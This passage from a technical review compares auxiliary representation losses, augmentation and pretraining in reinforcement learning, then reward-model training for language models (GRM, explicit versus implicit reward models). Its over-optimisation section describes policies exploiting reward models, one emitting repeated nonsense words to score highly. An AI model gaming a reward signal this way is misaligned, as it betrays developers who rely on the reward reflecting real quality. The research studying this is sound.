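MR.Q doesn't need recordings, because it learns its features during ordinary online training. One network turns the state into a feature vector, and a second combines this vector with the action. From the result, a linear layer predicts the next state's features, the reward and whether the episode ends. The agent then feeds the predicted features back in with the next recorded action and repeats the process for five steps. The loss adds up the errors:

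L = Σ over five steps of [ feature error + 0.1 × reward error + 0.1 × ending error ]

MR.Q takes its feature targets from a copy of the encoder that stays fixed for 250 steps at a time. The encoder is trained only on prediction, separately from the critic and the policy. MR.Q never uses its predictions to plan.

Fujimoto and colleagues ran it with the same settings in 118 environments. The table gives mean scores over ten seeds. The specialised agent is TD7 in the first two rows, DrQ-v2 in the third and Rainbow in the last. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model, and DreamerV3 trains its policy on experience that its model generates.

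| Benchmark | MR.Q | Specialised agent | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Gym locomotion tasks (TD3, a standard algorithm, = 1) | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| 28 DeepMind Control tasks from sensor readings (maximum 1,000) | 835 | 566 | 783 | 530 |
| The same 28 tasks from images | 602 | 510 | 492 | 463 |
| 57 Atari games (human = 1) | 2.54 | 1.08 | – | 3.74 |

No other agent in the table does as well across all four benchmarks, and DreamerV3 uses 40 times as many parameters on Atari. But the table provides little evidence about the value of prediction, because TD7, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 also learn features by predicting.

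Fujimoto and colleagues tested this directly with an ablation that removed all three predictive losses and trained the encoder through the critic instead. The mean score fell by 0.56 on Gym and, in shorter runs, by 0.78 on Atari. On the control tasks, where the maximum score on this scale is 1, it fell by 0.19 with sensor readings and 0.07 with images.

With sensor readings as input, nine of the 28 tasks accounted for about 90% of the drop in score when prediction was removed, and all nine involved the dog, the humanoid or the hopper. The trotting dog's score fell from 877 to 65 and the walking humanoid's from 662 to 84. The cheetah's score fell only from 914 to 871, and the walking two-legged robot's from 978 to 976. Prediction was essential for some difficult bodies but made little difference for many others.

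MR.Q's critic normally learns from the next three rewards plus an estimate of what follows. Using only one reward lowered the Atari score by 0.70, nearly as much as removing the predictive losses, even though this change has nothing to do with them. Keeping all the predictive losses but measuring reward error as a squared difference, instead of sorting rewards into categories as MR.Q normally does, lowered the score by 0.79. On Atari, a poorly chosen form of the objective was therefore as bad as having no objective, though the same change slightly raised the average on Gym. The main ablation removes all the predictions together, so it doesn't show whether predicting the next features or predicting the reward contributed more.

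### One agent for 200 tasks

If predictive losses help most on difficult problems, they might be especially valuable when one network has to learn many tasks. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MR.Q on a benchmark of 200 tasks that includes robot manipulation, locomotion, navigation and arcade games. The agent receives an encoded written instruction for each task. They mainly compared it with Newt, an agent built on TD-MPC2 that uses a learned model to search over possible action sequences before it acts. Most of the experiments used 10 million steps, rather than the 100 million or more that was usual in earlier work, to test how well the agents learn from limited experience.

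When trained separately on each of the benchmark's ten task groups, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all of them. On all 200 tasks together, its normalised score was 0.11 after 2 million steps, compared with 0.08 for Newt, but the two finished at about the same level. MR.Q also transferred better to 28 tasks outside the training set. It scored 0.13 against Newt's 0.09 before any further training and 0.62 against 0.55 after 200,000 more steps on each task, though Newt did at least as well on 11 of the 28.

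Newt's encoder also learns by predicting future features and rewards, so these results mainly concern planning. At least on these tasks, an agent can reach a given score without planning, and in less computing time. But the comparison depends on how well the planner estimates values. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one agent's score on a walking task fell from 5,699 to 1,028 when it used only two value networks.

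To find out what the predictive losses contribute, Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed MR.Q's encoder, leaving an agent with no representation objective. Its policy and critic received the raw sensor readings and the encoded instruction. MR.Q did better than this stripped-down agent in three of four groups of tasks and about equally well in the fourth. However, the stripped-down agent matched or beat Newt, which uses both predictive losses and planning, in all four. This result counts against the paper's claim that representation learning is the main driver of success across many tasks.

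In two groups of tasks, it took 89 and 66 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in MR.Q's features, compared with 21 and 15 for the stripped-down agent. The stripped-down agent also had more inactive critic units and larger value errors. These measurements fit the view that prediction keeps features varied and the critic able to learn, but they don't prove it, because removing the encoder also changed the network.

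### Which comparisons isolate the objective

An ideal test would change only the loss and keep the network, the data and the amount of training the same. The main comparisons differ in how close they come to this.

| Comparison | Same network | Same data | Same amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Nachum: pretrained features or raw readings | No, the encoder adds layers | Only in offline reinforcement learning | No, pretraining is extra |
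| Yang and Nachum: one objective or another | Same encoder | Yes | Same number of steps |
| Mazoure and colleagues: progress bonus with or without a pretrained encoder | Yes | Same human games | No, pretraining is extra |
| Fujimoto and colleagues: MR.Q with or without predictive losses | Yes | Same number of environment steps | Same number of steps, but less computation in each |
| Obando-Ceron and colleagues: MR.Q or the agent without an encoder | No | Same number of environment steps | No |

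MR.Q's own ablation is the best of these tests of whether prediction helps at all, but it gives the full agent more computation for each step of experience. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang et al., 2025) groups auxiliary losses with larger batches and more frequent updates as ways of using more training computation on the same experience. An agent without the loss might catch up if it used the same amount of computation in another way.

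Extra parameters alone don't seem to explain the gains from predictive losses. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained PPO with and without these losses at four network sizes on the half-cheetah and humanoid tasks. Larger networks brought plain PPO little or no benefit, and on the half-cheetah they sometimes did worse than smaller ones. PPO with predictive losses did better than plain PPO at every size. This is good evidence, but it covers only two tasks.

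An auxiliary loss can also come with extra information. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) separates the effects of the loss and the information in small tasks where an agent must track a hidden state. At each step, the agent sees an additional symbol that is usually noise but sometimes informative, and an auxiliary loss trains it to predict the symbol in advance. On a task that PPO struggled to learn from sparse rewards, the agent reached a reward of 0.93 with both the symbol and the loss, and 0.90 with the symbol alone, so the loss added little. It helped more on out-of-distribution tests, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80, and it also made the hidden state easier to read from the features. On simpler tasks, even training the network to predict the true hidden state added almost nothing, because PPO had already learned to track it.

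The scale of the inputs may also explain part of MR.Q's advantage. On Gym, MR.Q does not rescale the sensor readings. Liu and colleagues built an agent that matches MR.Q's design outside representation learning but puts all the readings on a common scale, using averages updated as the agent's experience changes. With auxiliary tasks, it equalled or beat leading agents across 87 environments. Without them, it was only slightly behind the best self-predictive agent on tasks with sensor readings.

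## The case that the gains have other causes

Putting sensor readings on a common scale is one way to improve an agent's input without an auxiliary loss. For agents that learn from images, the best-known example is random cropping, a form of image augmentation. A simulator draws a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, and the training program cuts out an 84-by-84 window at random from 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions. Moving the window shifts the robot by a few pixels but changes neither its pose nor the reward, so one recorded step gives the critic up to 289 different pictures that should all have the same value. A critic that relies on exact pixel positions will get some of these values wrong, and correcting those errors pushes the encoder towards features that stay the same when the picture shifts.

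Some of the gains first credited to contrastive losses may come from cropping. An influential agent called CURL makes two random crops of each image and trains its encoder to match them, using crops of other images as negatives. In control tasks, its critic and policy also learn from cropped images. Comparing CURL with an agent that sees whole images therefore tests the loss and the cropping together.

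Two other methods, RAD and DrQ, alter the images without adding a loss. RAD trains a standard agent on cropped or shifted images. DrQ makes two altered copies of each image and averages the critic's estimates for them, so that a random shift has less influence on what the critic learns.

### Nineteen losses with the same crop

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) built a shared framework in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* to separate the effect of the auxiliary loss from the effect of cropping the images. The framework uses SAC for robot control and a data-efficient version of Rainbow for Atari games. On each batch of experience, the SAC agent first learns from reward and then trains its encoder on an auxiliary loss. They tried 19 losses with the same policy network and the same crop from 100 to 84 pixels. Without its auxiliary loss, each of these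 agents is a plain agent with cropping.

Six of the losses match two crops of the same picture, as CURL's does. Two train the network to recognise a picture's rotation or to tell whether two frames are in the right order, and two are forms of reconstruction. In the other nine, the network receives the current picture's features and one of three items (the next picture's features, the action or the reward), and predicts one or both of the other two.

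The main comparison covers six simulated control tasks, with 100,000 steps and ten seeds per task. For each task, Li and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations each method scored above or below the average method, then added up the six results. A total of 0 is therefore average for this group of methods. The table shows some of the totals and the scores on three of the tasks.

| Agent | Cartpole | Cheetah | Walker | Total over six tasks |
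|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cropping, no auxiliary loss | 225 | 121 | 100 | −8.9 |
| Random crop only | 563 | 172 | 422 | 1.0 |
| Same crop and CURL's contrastive loss | 472 | 215 | 443 | 1.1 |
| Same crop and an inverse model | 494 | 172 | 485 | 2.3 |
| Same crop and reward prediction | 518 | 279 | 520 | 3.8 |
| Same crop and DINO, which matches crops without negatives | 686 | 198 | 415 | 4.0 |
| RAD | 786 | 388 | 522 | 5.3 |
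| Best mixture of losses from a search | 613 | 314 | 697 | 5.5 |
| DrQ | 692 | 360 | 524 | 6.0 |

Cropping raised the total by 9.9 points, and CURL's contrastive loss added only 0.1. Compared with cropping alone, CURL did better on three tasks and worse on the other three. Eleven of the 19 losses failed to beat the plain agent with cropping, and two of them did worse than the agent without cropping. None of the single or hand-combined losses in this comparison beat RAD or DrQ. On a harder version of the reaching task, the plain agent with cropping scored 262, higher than every agent with an auxiliary loss that Li and colleagues tested on it.

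Every loss that helped, apart from CURL, its two variants and DINO, predicts the reward, the action or both. Predicting the next features alone gave a total of −6.2 and a cheetah score below 1 out of 1,000. A score that low would be consistent with collapsed features, which predicting the next features does not prevent on its own.

RAD and DrQ also benefited from a better choice of augmentation. Starting from an 88-pixel image instead of a 100-pixel one raised the plain agent's cheetah score from 172 to 355 but lowered its walker score from 422 to 192. When DrQ used the same 100-pixel crop as the auxiliary losses, its total fell from 6.0 to 3.9, about the same as DINO and reward prediction. The best losses therefore helped about as much as DrQ's averaging. The six-task comparison doesn't show how well reward prediction would do with the augmentation that RAD or DrQ normally uses.

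### The search for a better mixture

A useful loss can also look useless if it is weighted poorly. One hand-made combination of losses predicted the next image's 50 features and the reward, and averaged the error over all 51 numbers, so the reward made up only about 2% of the loss. When Li and colleagues weighted the two predictions equally, the score rose from 12 to 216 on the cheetah task and from 636 to 882 on the reaching task.

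To choose weights systematically, they ran an evolutionary search over six loss weights and two crop sizes. The search trained agents with each candidate combination, measured their scores and moved the candidates towards the best ones found so far. The first search used 50 candidates, 15 rounds and five seeds on the cheetah task, or about 3,750 training runs. A longer search on the same task found a combination that scored 414 on cheetah, higher than RAD or DrQ, but totalled only 4.9 over the six tasks.

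A third search covered all six tasks at once and found the mixture in the table. That mixture narrowly beat RAD but not DrQ, even though the researchers had tuned it on the same tasks they used for the comparison. All three searches gave CURL's loss a weight of 0.005 or less. The third put nearly all the weight on predicting the action and reward from two consecutive images.

Li and colleagues conclude that auxiliary losses do not meaningfully improve on augmentation alone. Their results support this more clearly when the comparison is with the best augmentation than when both agents use similar augmentation. The last search chose crop sizes of 88 and 89 pixels, and the plain agent with an 88-pixel crop had a total of 0.2, compared with 5.5 for the mixture. The two agents did not crop identically, and the search had the advantage of tuning, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the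 losses contributed something. A developer who can find a good augmentation may still not need the losses.

### Atari games and a real robot arm

Cropping can't explain the results on Atari, because it made the agent worse there. Li and colleagues tested seven games with 20 seeds each. The plain agent's total was 2.1 without augmentation and −2.2 with it. Of the nine single or hand-combined losses, only reconstruction beat the plain agent, with a total of 4.8. On the control tasks, though, reconstruction had done worse than cropping alone. A mixture of losses found by a search on Frostbite did worse than the plain agent overall. These differences are uncertain because scores varied widely across seeds. On Frostbite, the plain agent averaged 873 with a standard deviation of 835.

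The researchers also trained a real robot arm to move its tip close to a cube. Two cameras filmed the arm, and between attempts the arm picked up the cube and dropped it somewhere new, so training needed no human help. Over ten seeds of 100,000 steps, the agent without cropping failed to learn. The plain agent with cropping did best, ahead of CURL, DrQ and the mixture from the first search. But that search used the simulated cheetah, so the experiment tested whether the mixture's weights transfer to a very different task.

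### Simple predictions with videos in the background

Benchmark pictures usually show a robot against a plain background, which may hide the differences between objectives. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) made six control tasks harder by playing natural videos behind the robots. They added only two auxiliary losses to an agent based on SAC, one for predicting the features of the next picture and one for predicting the reward from those predicted features. The agent uses no augmentation, contrastive loss or reconstruction.

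This simple agent outperformed two more elaborate ones. Dreamer, which learns to predict its environment by reconstructing pictures, did well with plain backgrounds. With video backgrounds, it failed on some tasks and did worse than the simple agent on most. TIA, which extends Dreamer by trying to separate the robot from the background, also did worse than the simple agent. Adding reconstruction to the simple agent lowered its scores. The features probably captured the video at the expense of the robot, as they can capture the wall at the expense of the bead in the hoop example.

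Tomar and colleagues then removed each loss in turn. Without reward prediction, the features collapsed and performance fell sharply. The critic also learns from rewards, but its estimates are noisy early in training, especially with a video playing. Removing next-feature prediction caused only a slight drop on most tasks, so most of the gain came from reward prediction.

A linear reward predictor attached to the features did much worse than one with a hidden layer. Tomar and colleagues suggest that a linear predictor may push the encoder to keep only what determines the immediate reward. A running robot's reward may depend only on how its centre of mass moves, but the policy also needs the angles and speeds of the joints.

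These experiments also suggest why cropping works so well on this benchmark. The robot is always in the middle of the picture, so cropping removes some of the background and never the robot. Flipping and rotating the picture, which leave the background video in place, did no better than the simple agent. On two tasks, the average score with cropping fell from 0.34 to 0.30 when the researchers moved the robot off centre, and to 0.23 when they zoomed out. This is weak evidence, because the reported standard errors or deviations range from 0.08 to 0.14, though the researchers call the drop drastic. With cropping, the simple agent did about as well as RAD, so the simple agent's two losses added little to cropping.

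On 25 Atari games, reward and feature prediction brought no clear benefit over DER, the version of Rainbow on which Tomar and colleagues built their agent. SPR, which adds self-prediction and augmentation to DER, had the best overall results. Its gain seems to require both additions. SPR without augmentation did no better than DER, and DER with augmentation but no self-prediction had the worst results of any agent.

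### When an auxiliary loss helps

More recent results support the narrower claim that the value of an auxiliary loss depends on the setting, including the amount of fresh data. The algorithm in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* collects a large batch of experience, trains on it and throws it away. Removing the self-predictive loss had little effect on average with batches of 131,072 steps, but hurt performance more with batches of 32,768. Fresh data may therefore provide some of the same benefit as the loss.

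Self-prediction helps in some tasks and harms in others. The paper also conjectures that it may help the critic retain information when rewards are uninformative, but interfere when they are informative enough. Other parts of the algorithm mattered more. Removing the KL penalty, which limits how far each update can move the policy, was the only change that brought performance below PPO's.

An agent with little new data can also train more often on the data it has stored. In *R2R2*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared one training update per step with 20. They added self-prediction to SimbaV2, a strong agent that normally lacks it. They also tested R2R2, a pair of penalties that discourage features from varying too little or duplicating one another. The table shows average scores on 11 tasks, relative to each base agent with one update per step.

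| Agent | 1 update per step | 20 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| SimbaV2 with self-prediction | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| SimbaV2 with self-prediction and R2R2 | 1.15 | 1.38 |
| TD7 with layer normalisation | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| TD7 with layer normalisation and R2R2 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

Self-prediction improved SimbaV2 in both conditions, so a carefully designed modern network doesn't necessarily make the loss redundant. But adding self-prediction also gave SimbaV2 an extra encoder, and its policy and critic receive that encoder's features alongside the original sensor readings. A mismatched-target control, like those researchers have run on language agents, would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the larger network.

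TD7 already includes self-prediction, but it still overfitted. Its score with layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal values in a stable range, fell by 12% when it trained 20 times per step. Song and colleagues separately analysed ordinary TD7 on a standing humanoid and found that heavy data reuse left the features with almost no variation in many directions, a partial form of collapse that R2R2 prevented. An auxiliary objective can therefore need its own regulariser when data are scarce, which is also when the objective should be most useful.

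Difficulty also matters. *When Does Reward Teach State?*, a 2026 study of tasks with a hidden state, includes a family of tasks in which an agent helps write a binary number. The agent chooses about half the digits, and the environment picks the others at random. The agent gets a reward only if the finished number is divisible by k, so it should keep track of the remainder when the number so far is divided by k. For k = 5, if the remainder is 2 and the next digit is 1, then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the new remainder is 0.

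The study trained PPO agents with and without an auxiliary loss for predicting the true remainder. Adding the loss changed the reward, as a share of the best achievable, by −0.01 for k = 2, +0.03 for k = 3, +0.26 for k = 5, and +0.43 for k = 11. The loss isn't practical, because it needs the hidden state as its target, but the results show that a representation objective can be valuable on a hard task even if it is useless on an easier one of the same kind.

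Better optimisation can sometimes replace the loss. For k = 3, a simpler algorithm called A2C scored 0.51, barely above the 0.48 that random play achieves. PPO reached 0.96 with the same network and method of assigning credit for rewards. A2C reached 0.95 when trained for five times as long. On another task, in which the number of 1s had to be even, A2C still did no better than random play after the longer training.

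The study's practical loss, which predicts an extra symbol at each step, mattered less than the symbols themselves. For k = 5, the agent scored about 0.50 when the symbols were pure noise. When one symbol in ten revealed the remainder, it scored 0.90 even without the loss. Adding the loss helped little except on strings longer than those in training. A different loss, which predicted the current digit, added nothing on two easier tasks and sometimes lowered the reward.

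### How far the evidence conflicts

Supporters of representation objectives can reply that most of these experiments test joint online training, often from images, rather than pretraining on offline data. Yang and Nachum's robots learned from sensor readings, so image augmentation can't explain their offline gains. In joint training, every image comes with a reward, so the auxiliary loss must find something useful in experience the main loss already uses. With offline data, the auxiliary loss can also learn from experience that has no rewards.

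Li and colleagues tested pretraining in an appendix. They collected 100,000 steps of experience, either from random play or from another agent as it trained, and used them to train an encoder without the rewards. A plain agent with cropping then started from this encoder and learned online for another 100,000 steps, while still adjusting the encoder. The table shows the results for an encoder pretrained by reconstruction.

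| Agent | Cup | Cartpole | Cheetah | Finger | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 100,000 online steps | 541 | 563 | 172 | 725 | 654 | 422 |
| Pretrained on random play, 100,000 online steps | 903 | 736 | 405 | 794 | 858 | 108 |
| Pretrained on another agent's experience, 100,000 online steps | 915 | 759 | 420 | 870 | 758 | 308 |
| Plain, 200,000 online steps | 945 | 851 | 424 | 869 | 912 | 658 |

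Li and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps because of the extra data, since the plain agent with 200,000 steps matched or beat the pretrained agents. That objection is fair if the agent could have spent the extra steps learning from reward. But if the extra data have no rewards, or if online experience is hard to collect, the relevant comparison is with the plain agent that had 100,000 online steps. The agent pretrained on random play beat that agent on five of the six tasks and more than doubled its cheetah score, but scored about three quarters lower on the walker task.

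Like the main experiments, this appendix is limited to simulated robots, images and short training runs. It also supports pretraining for only some objectives. Reconstruction gained more from pretraining than from joint training with twice as many online steps, but CURL and DINO usually did better with the longer joint training.

The two bodies of evidence therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They do disagree about online training from images, where a good augmentation often improves performance as much as an auxiliary loss or more. Even there, the results for MR.Q agree with the sceptics' experiments, since removing its predictive losses reduced performance much less with images than with sensor readings. Neither side has shown that features don't matter. When Li and colleagues compared agents on the cartpole task, those whose features revealed the robot's true state more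 accurately tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.63 between the error in the revealed state and the score. Cropping may itself work by improving the features.

Preference training has few labels and plentiful text, so it is closer to the comparison in which pretraining did better on five of six tasks than to the one in which it did worse. However, the robots' encoders started with random weights, so any useful pretraining added something they lacked.

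## The case that language pretraining already supplies the representation

A language model begins preference training with the features it learned by predicting text, so it has much less left to learn than a robot's untrained encoder does. If those features already contain most of what a reward model needs, preference training should mainly adapt them to the new task without damaging them.

Next-token prediction closely resembles the contrastive losses used in control tasks. The model has an output vector w_v for every token v in its vocabulary, and it computes a hidden state h from the text so far. If the next token is y, the loss is

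L = −h·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h·w_v)

The next-token prediction loss is InfoNCE with every other token in the vocabulary as a negative. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes this loss as a form of joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a self-predictive method that predicts the features of one part of the data from those of another. Here the two parts are the beginning of a document and its continuation, and the sum over the vocabulary prevents collapse.

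The paper also argues, heuristically, that this pairing makes some of the features encode irrelevant detail. The beginning and the continuation have the same author, so wording and style help with the prediction, just as the wall in the hoop example helps identify a picture from the same episode. A reward model therefore inherits features for style as well as content, and a few thousand labels may not be enough to teach it which to rely on.

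### How a new reward head can distort features

Developers usually start the reward head with random weights, although the backbone is pretrained. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can damage the pretrained features. The score is u·h, where u is the head's weight vector and h is the response's hidden state. The reward loss pushes the chosen response's hidden state towards u and the rejected one's away from it, with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the human's choice. At the start, P is about 0.5 and u is random, so the first updates move the features in a direction unrelated to quality. The head later adapts to the altered features of the training examples, but it may score other kinds of text wrongly. Kumar and colleagues showed this effect in 2022, in theory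 and in image recognition.

Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in preference training by comparing ordinary fine-tuning with training only a small non-linear head on a frozen backbone. Both models used gemma-2B-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large public dataset. Out-of-distribution accuracy was tested on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. With 8,000 training pairs, the fine-tuned model was more accurate in distribution than the model with the frozen backbone (66.1% against 62.2%) but less accurate on HHH-Alignment (65.1% against 68.8%). The two were level on MT-Bench.

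### The Generalizable Reward Model

Yang and colleagues' solution, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the original language-model head next to the new reward head. Both heads read the same hidden states, and training minimises

L = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_text

The default text loss trains the language head to give the chosen response a high probability. This is close to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good answers. The text loss has a weight α of only 0.01, or 0.001 if the reward head is linear. GRM technically uses an auxiliary objective, but that objective repeats the backbone's pretraining task.

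The table shows accuracy in per cent. The ensemble averages the scores of three reward models.

| Training pairs | Reward model | In distribution | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
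| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 400,000 pairs, GRM beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but by only 1.1 in distribution. On both out-of-distribution tests, GRM with 40,000 pairs beat ordinary fine-tuning with 400,000. But HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so 6.4 points is roughly 14 more correct rankings.

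The results with the frozen backbone are the strongest evidence against the idea that pretraining already supplies the whole representation. In-distribution accuracy rose only from 62.2% with 8,000 pairs to 63.8% with 400,000. Either the final hidden state lacks information that the task needs, or it holds that information in a form that a small head can't extract. Fine-tuning the backbone overcame much of this limit once there were enough labels.

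On RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, the gains were also larger when there were fewer labels. With Mistral 7B Instruct as the backbone, GRM with a linear head raised the average score from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000 preference pairs and from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000. In another run, Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a bigger preference dataset. GRM scored 87.0%, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model with the same backbone and training data.

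### An adversary that exploits the reward model

Yang and colleagues derive their text losses from a contest between the reward model and a policy that tries to exploit it:

minimise over θ: L_reward(θ) + γ·max_π { E[r_θ(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

The part in braces is the usual objective for training a policy. As in DPO, the policy that maximises it is π\* = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The maximum is the average of β·log Z, so the reward model should keep Z small.

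Bradley-Terry uses only the differences between scores, so we can shift the scores until those of the chosen responses average 0. The adversary's gain, β·log Z, then equals −β·log(π\*(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x)) on average. Minimising this gain means maximising the average log-probability that π\* gives to the chosen responses, which is the SFT objective.

For example, suppose only two responses are possible, both equally likely under π_ref, and β = 1. The reward model scores the chosen response 0. If it scores the other −2, π\* picks the chosen response with probability 0.88 and the adversary's gain is −0.57. If it mistakenly scores the other +2, the probability falls to 0.12 and the gain rises to 1.43. The SFT loss penalises the second scoring much more heavily.

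In the same derivation, writing part of the reward loss in terms of π\* instead of r turns it into the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the DPO loss helped less than the SFT loss as a regulariser. With 40,000 pairs, the DPO version of GRM scored 71.6% on HHH-Alignment, a DPO version without the reference model scored 76.6%, and the SFT version scored 78.7%. With 400,000 pairs, all three scored within a percentage point of one another.

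In the contest, the scores fully determine π\*. GRM departs from the derivation by replacing π\* with a separate language head that shares only the hidden states. Yang and colleagues also tried a regulariser that raised the chosen responses' scores directly, without a language head. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 70.0% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. That version omitted Z, so it isn't a clean test of the theory, but the result suggests that GRM's benefit comes from making the backbone keep predicting text.

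### Preserving old features or learning new ones

If GRM only preserves the pretrained features, training the model to predict ordinary text should work as well as training it to predict the chosen responses. Yang and colleagues tested this with a sample of web pages, papers and books the same size as the preference dataset. With 400,000 examples, ordinary text gave 79.2% on HHH-Alignment, almost the same as GRM's 79.8%. With 40,000, it gave 74.5%, halfway between ordinary fine-tuning at 70.3% and GRM at 78.7%. Preservation could explain nearly all of the gain with the larger dataset and about half with the smaller one. The rest presumably came from learning to model the kind of responses the reward model judges.

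The results also depend on the weight given to the SFT loss. GRM uses an unusual form of this loss, −log σ(β·log π(y_c | x)). With the standard form and 40,000 pairs, HHH-Alignment accuracy was 80.7% at a weight of 0.001 but 72.4% at 0.005. As in the control experiments, a bad weight can hide most of the benefit.

An independent test of GRM-style SFT regularisation gave mixed results. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) added it to reward models trained on 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. RewardBench accuracy rose from 74.1% to 77.4% with Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 72.8% to 71.2% with Llama 3.2 3B. The 3B model's accuracy also fell on HHH-Alignment and on in-distribution data.

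### Optimising responses against the reward model

Yang and colleagues next tested whether GRM reduces over-optimisation. As a stand-in for true quality, they used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They then trained the competing reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. As n grows, the selected responses move further from the policy's usual ones. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5 at the largest n, 405. With the ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score of the selected responses stalled and then fell, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising. With GRM, the gold score kept rising and reached about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model.

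The contrast was sharper under PPO. Gold scores for policies trained against the other reward models began to fall early in training, while those for the GRM-trained policy rose along with GRM's own scores. One policy, trained against the lowest score in an ensemble, answered a question about flying a kite with a repeated string of nonsense words. GPT-4o compared responses to 100 prompts. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, it preferred the GRM-trained policy in 68% of cases and the policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 27%. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the figures were 73% and 21%. The rest were ties.

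These tests exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Yang and colleagues set PPO's KL penalty to zero. Developers normally keep that penalty, so GRM may add less in practice. The gold score also measures agreement with another model trained on the same collection rather than with people. Still, GRM kept its advantage when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels.

### Hidden states or token probabilities

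How a reward model computes its score also affects how well it uses pretrained features. An explicit reward model computes the score from the final hidden state, while an implicit one, as in DPO, computes it from the response's probability relative to the reference model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, training both from the same language models with the same data and loss.

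They first analysed a single training step in which the hidden states stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For an explicit model, the score of a new response changes by approximately

η·(1 − P)·h_new·(h_c − h_r)

where η is the learning rate and h_c and h_r are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. The words of the new response matter only through h_new. If pretraining has given a paraphrase nearly the same hidden state as the chosen response, its score rises too.

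An implicit model's scores depend directly on the tokens. Suppose the chosen answer to a prompt is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", each a single token. The loss depends on log π(Yes) − log π(No). The sum over the vocabulary is the same in both terms and cancels, so training changes only the output vectors of "Yes" and "No". The vectors for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change. Razin and colleagues proved that the implicit model's accuracy on such unseen tokens stays at 50%, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank them correctly if "Sure" has a hidden state like that of "Yes".

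With longer responses, the implicit model can even learn the reverse of the intended preference. If two tokens are plausible in the same place, making one more likely tends to make the other less likely, so raising the score of a chosen response may lower the score of its paraphrase. Razin and colleagues tested this with four small language models, this time training the whole network. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen responses always expressed agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far below chance.

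The researchers then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, and on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
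| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models handled new wording better than implicit ones, as the theory predicts. But their accuracy still fell by almost nine points on paraphrases and translations of the chat responses, so the hidden states don't capture meaning independently of wording. The theory also doesn't explain why, among models trained on chat, the implicit ones were ten points more accurate on mathematics and code.

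Razin and colleagues ruled out another explanation for the gap. Some researchers had suggested that implicit reward models do worse because they are also text generators, and writing a correct answer is harder than checking one. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once. Implicit models identified correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for explicit ones, even though the implicit models couldn't write a single correct route.

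### Further pretraining on unlabelled responses

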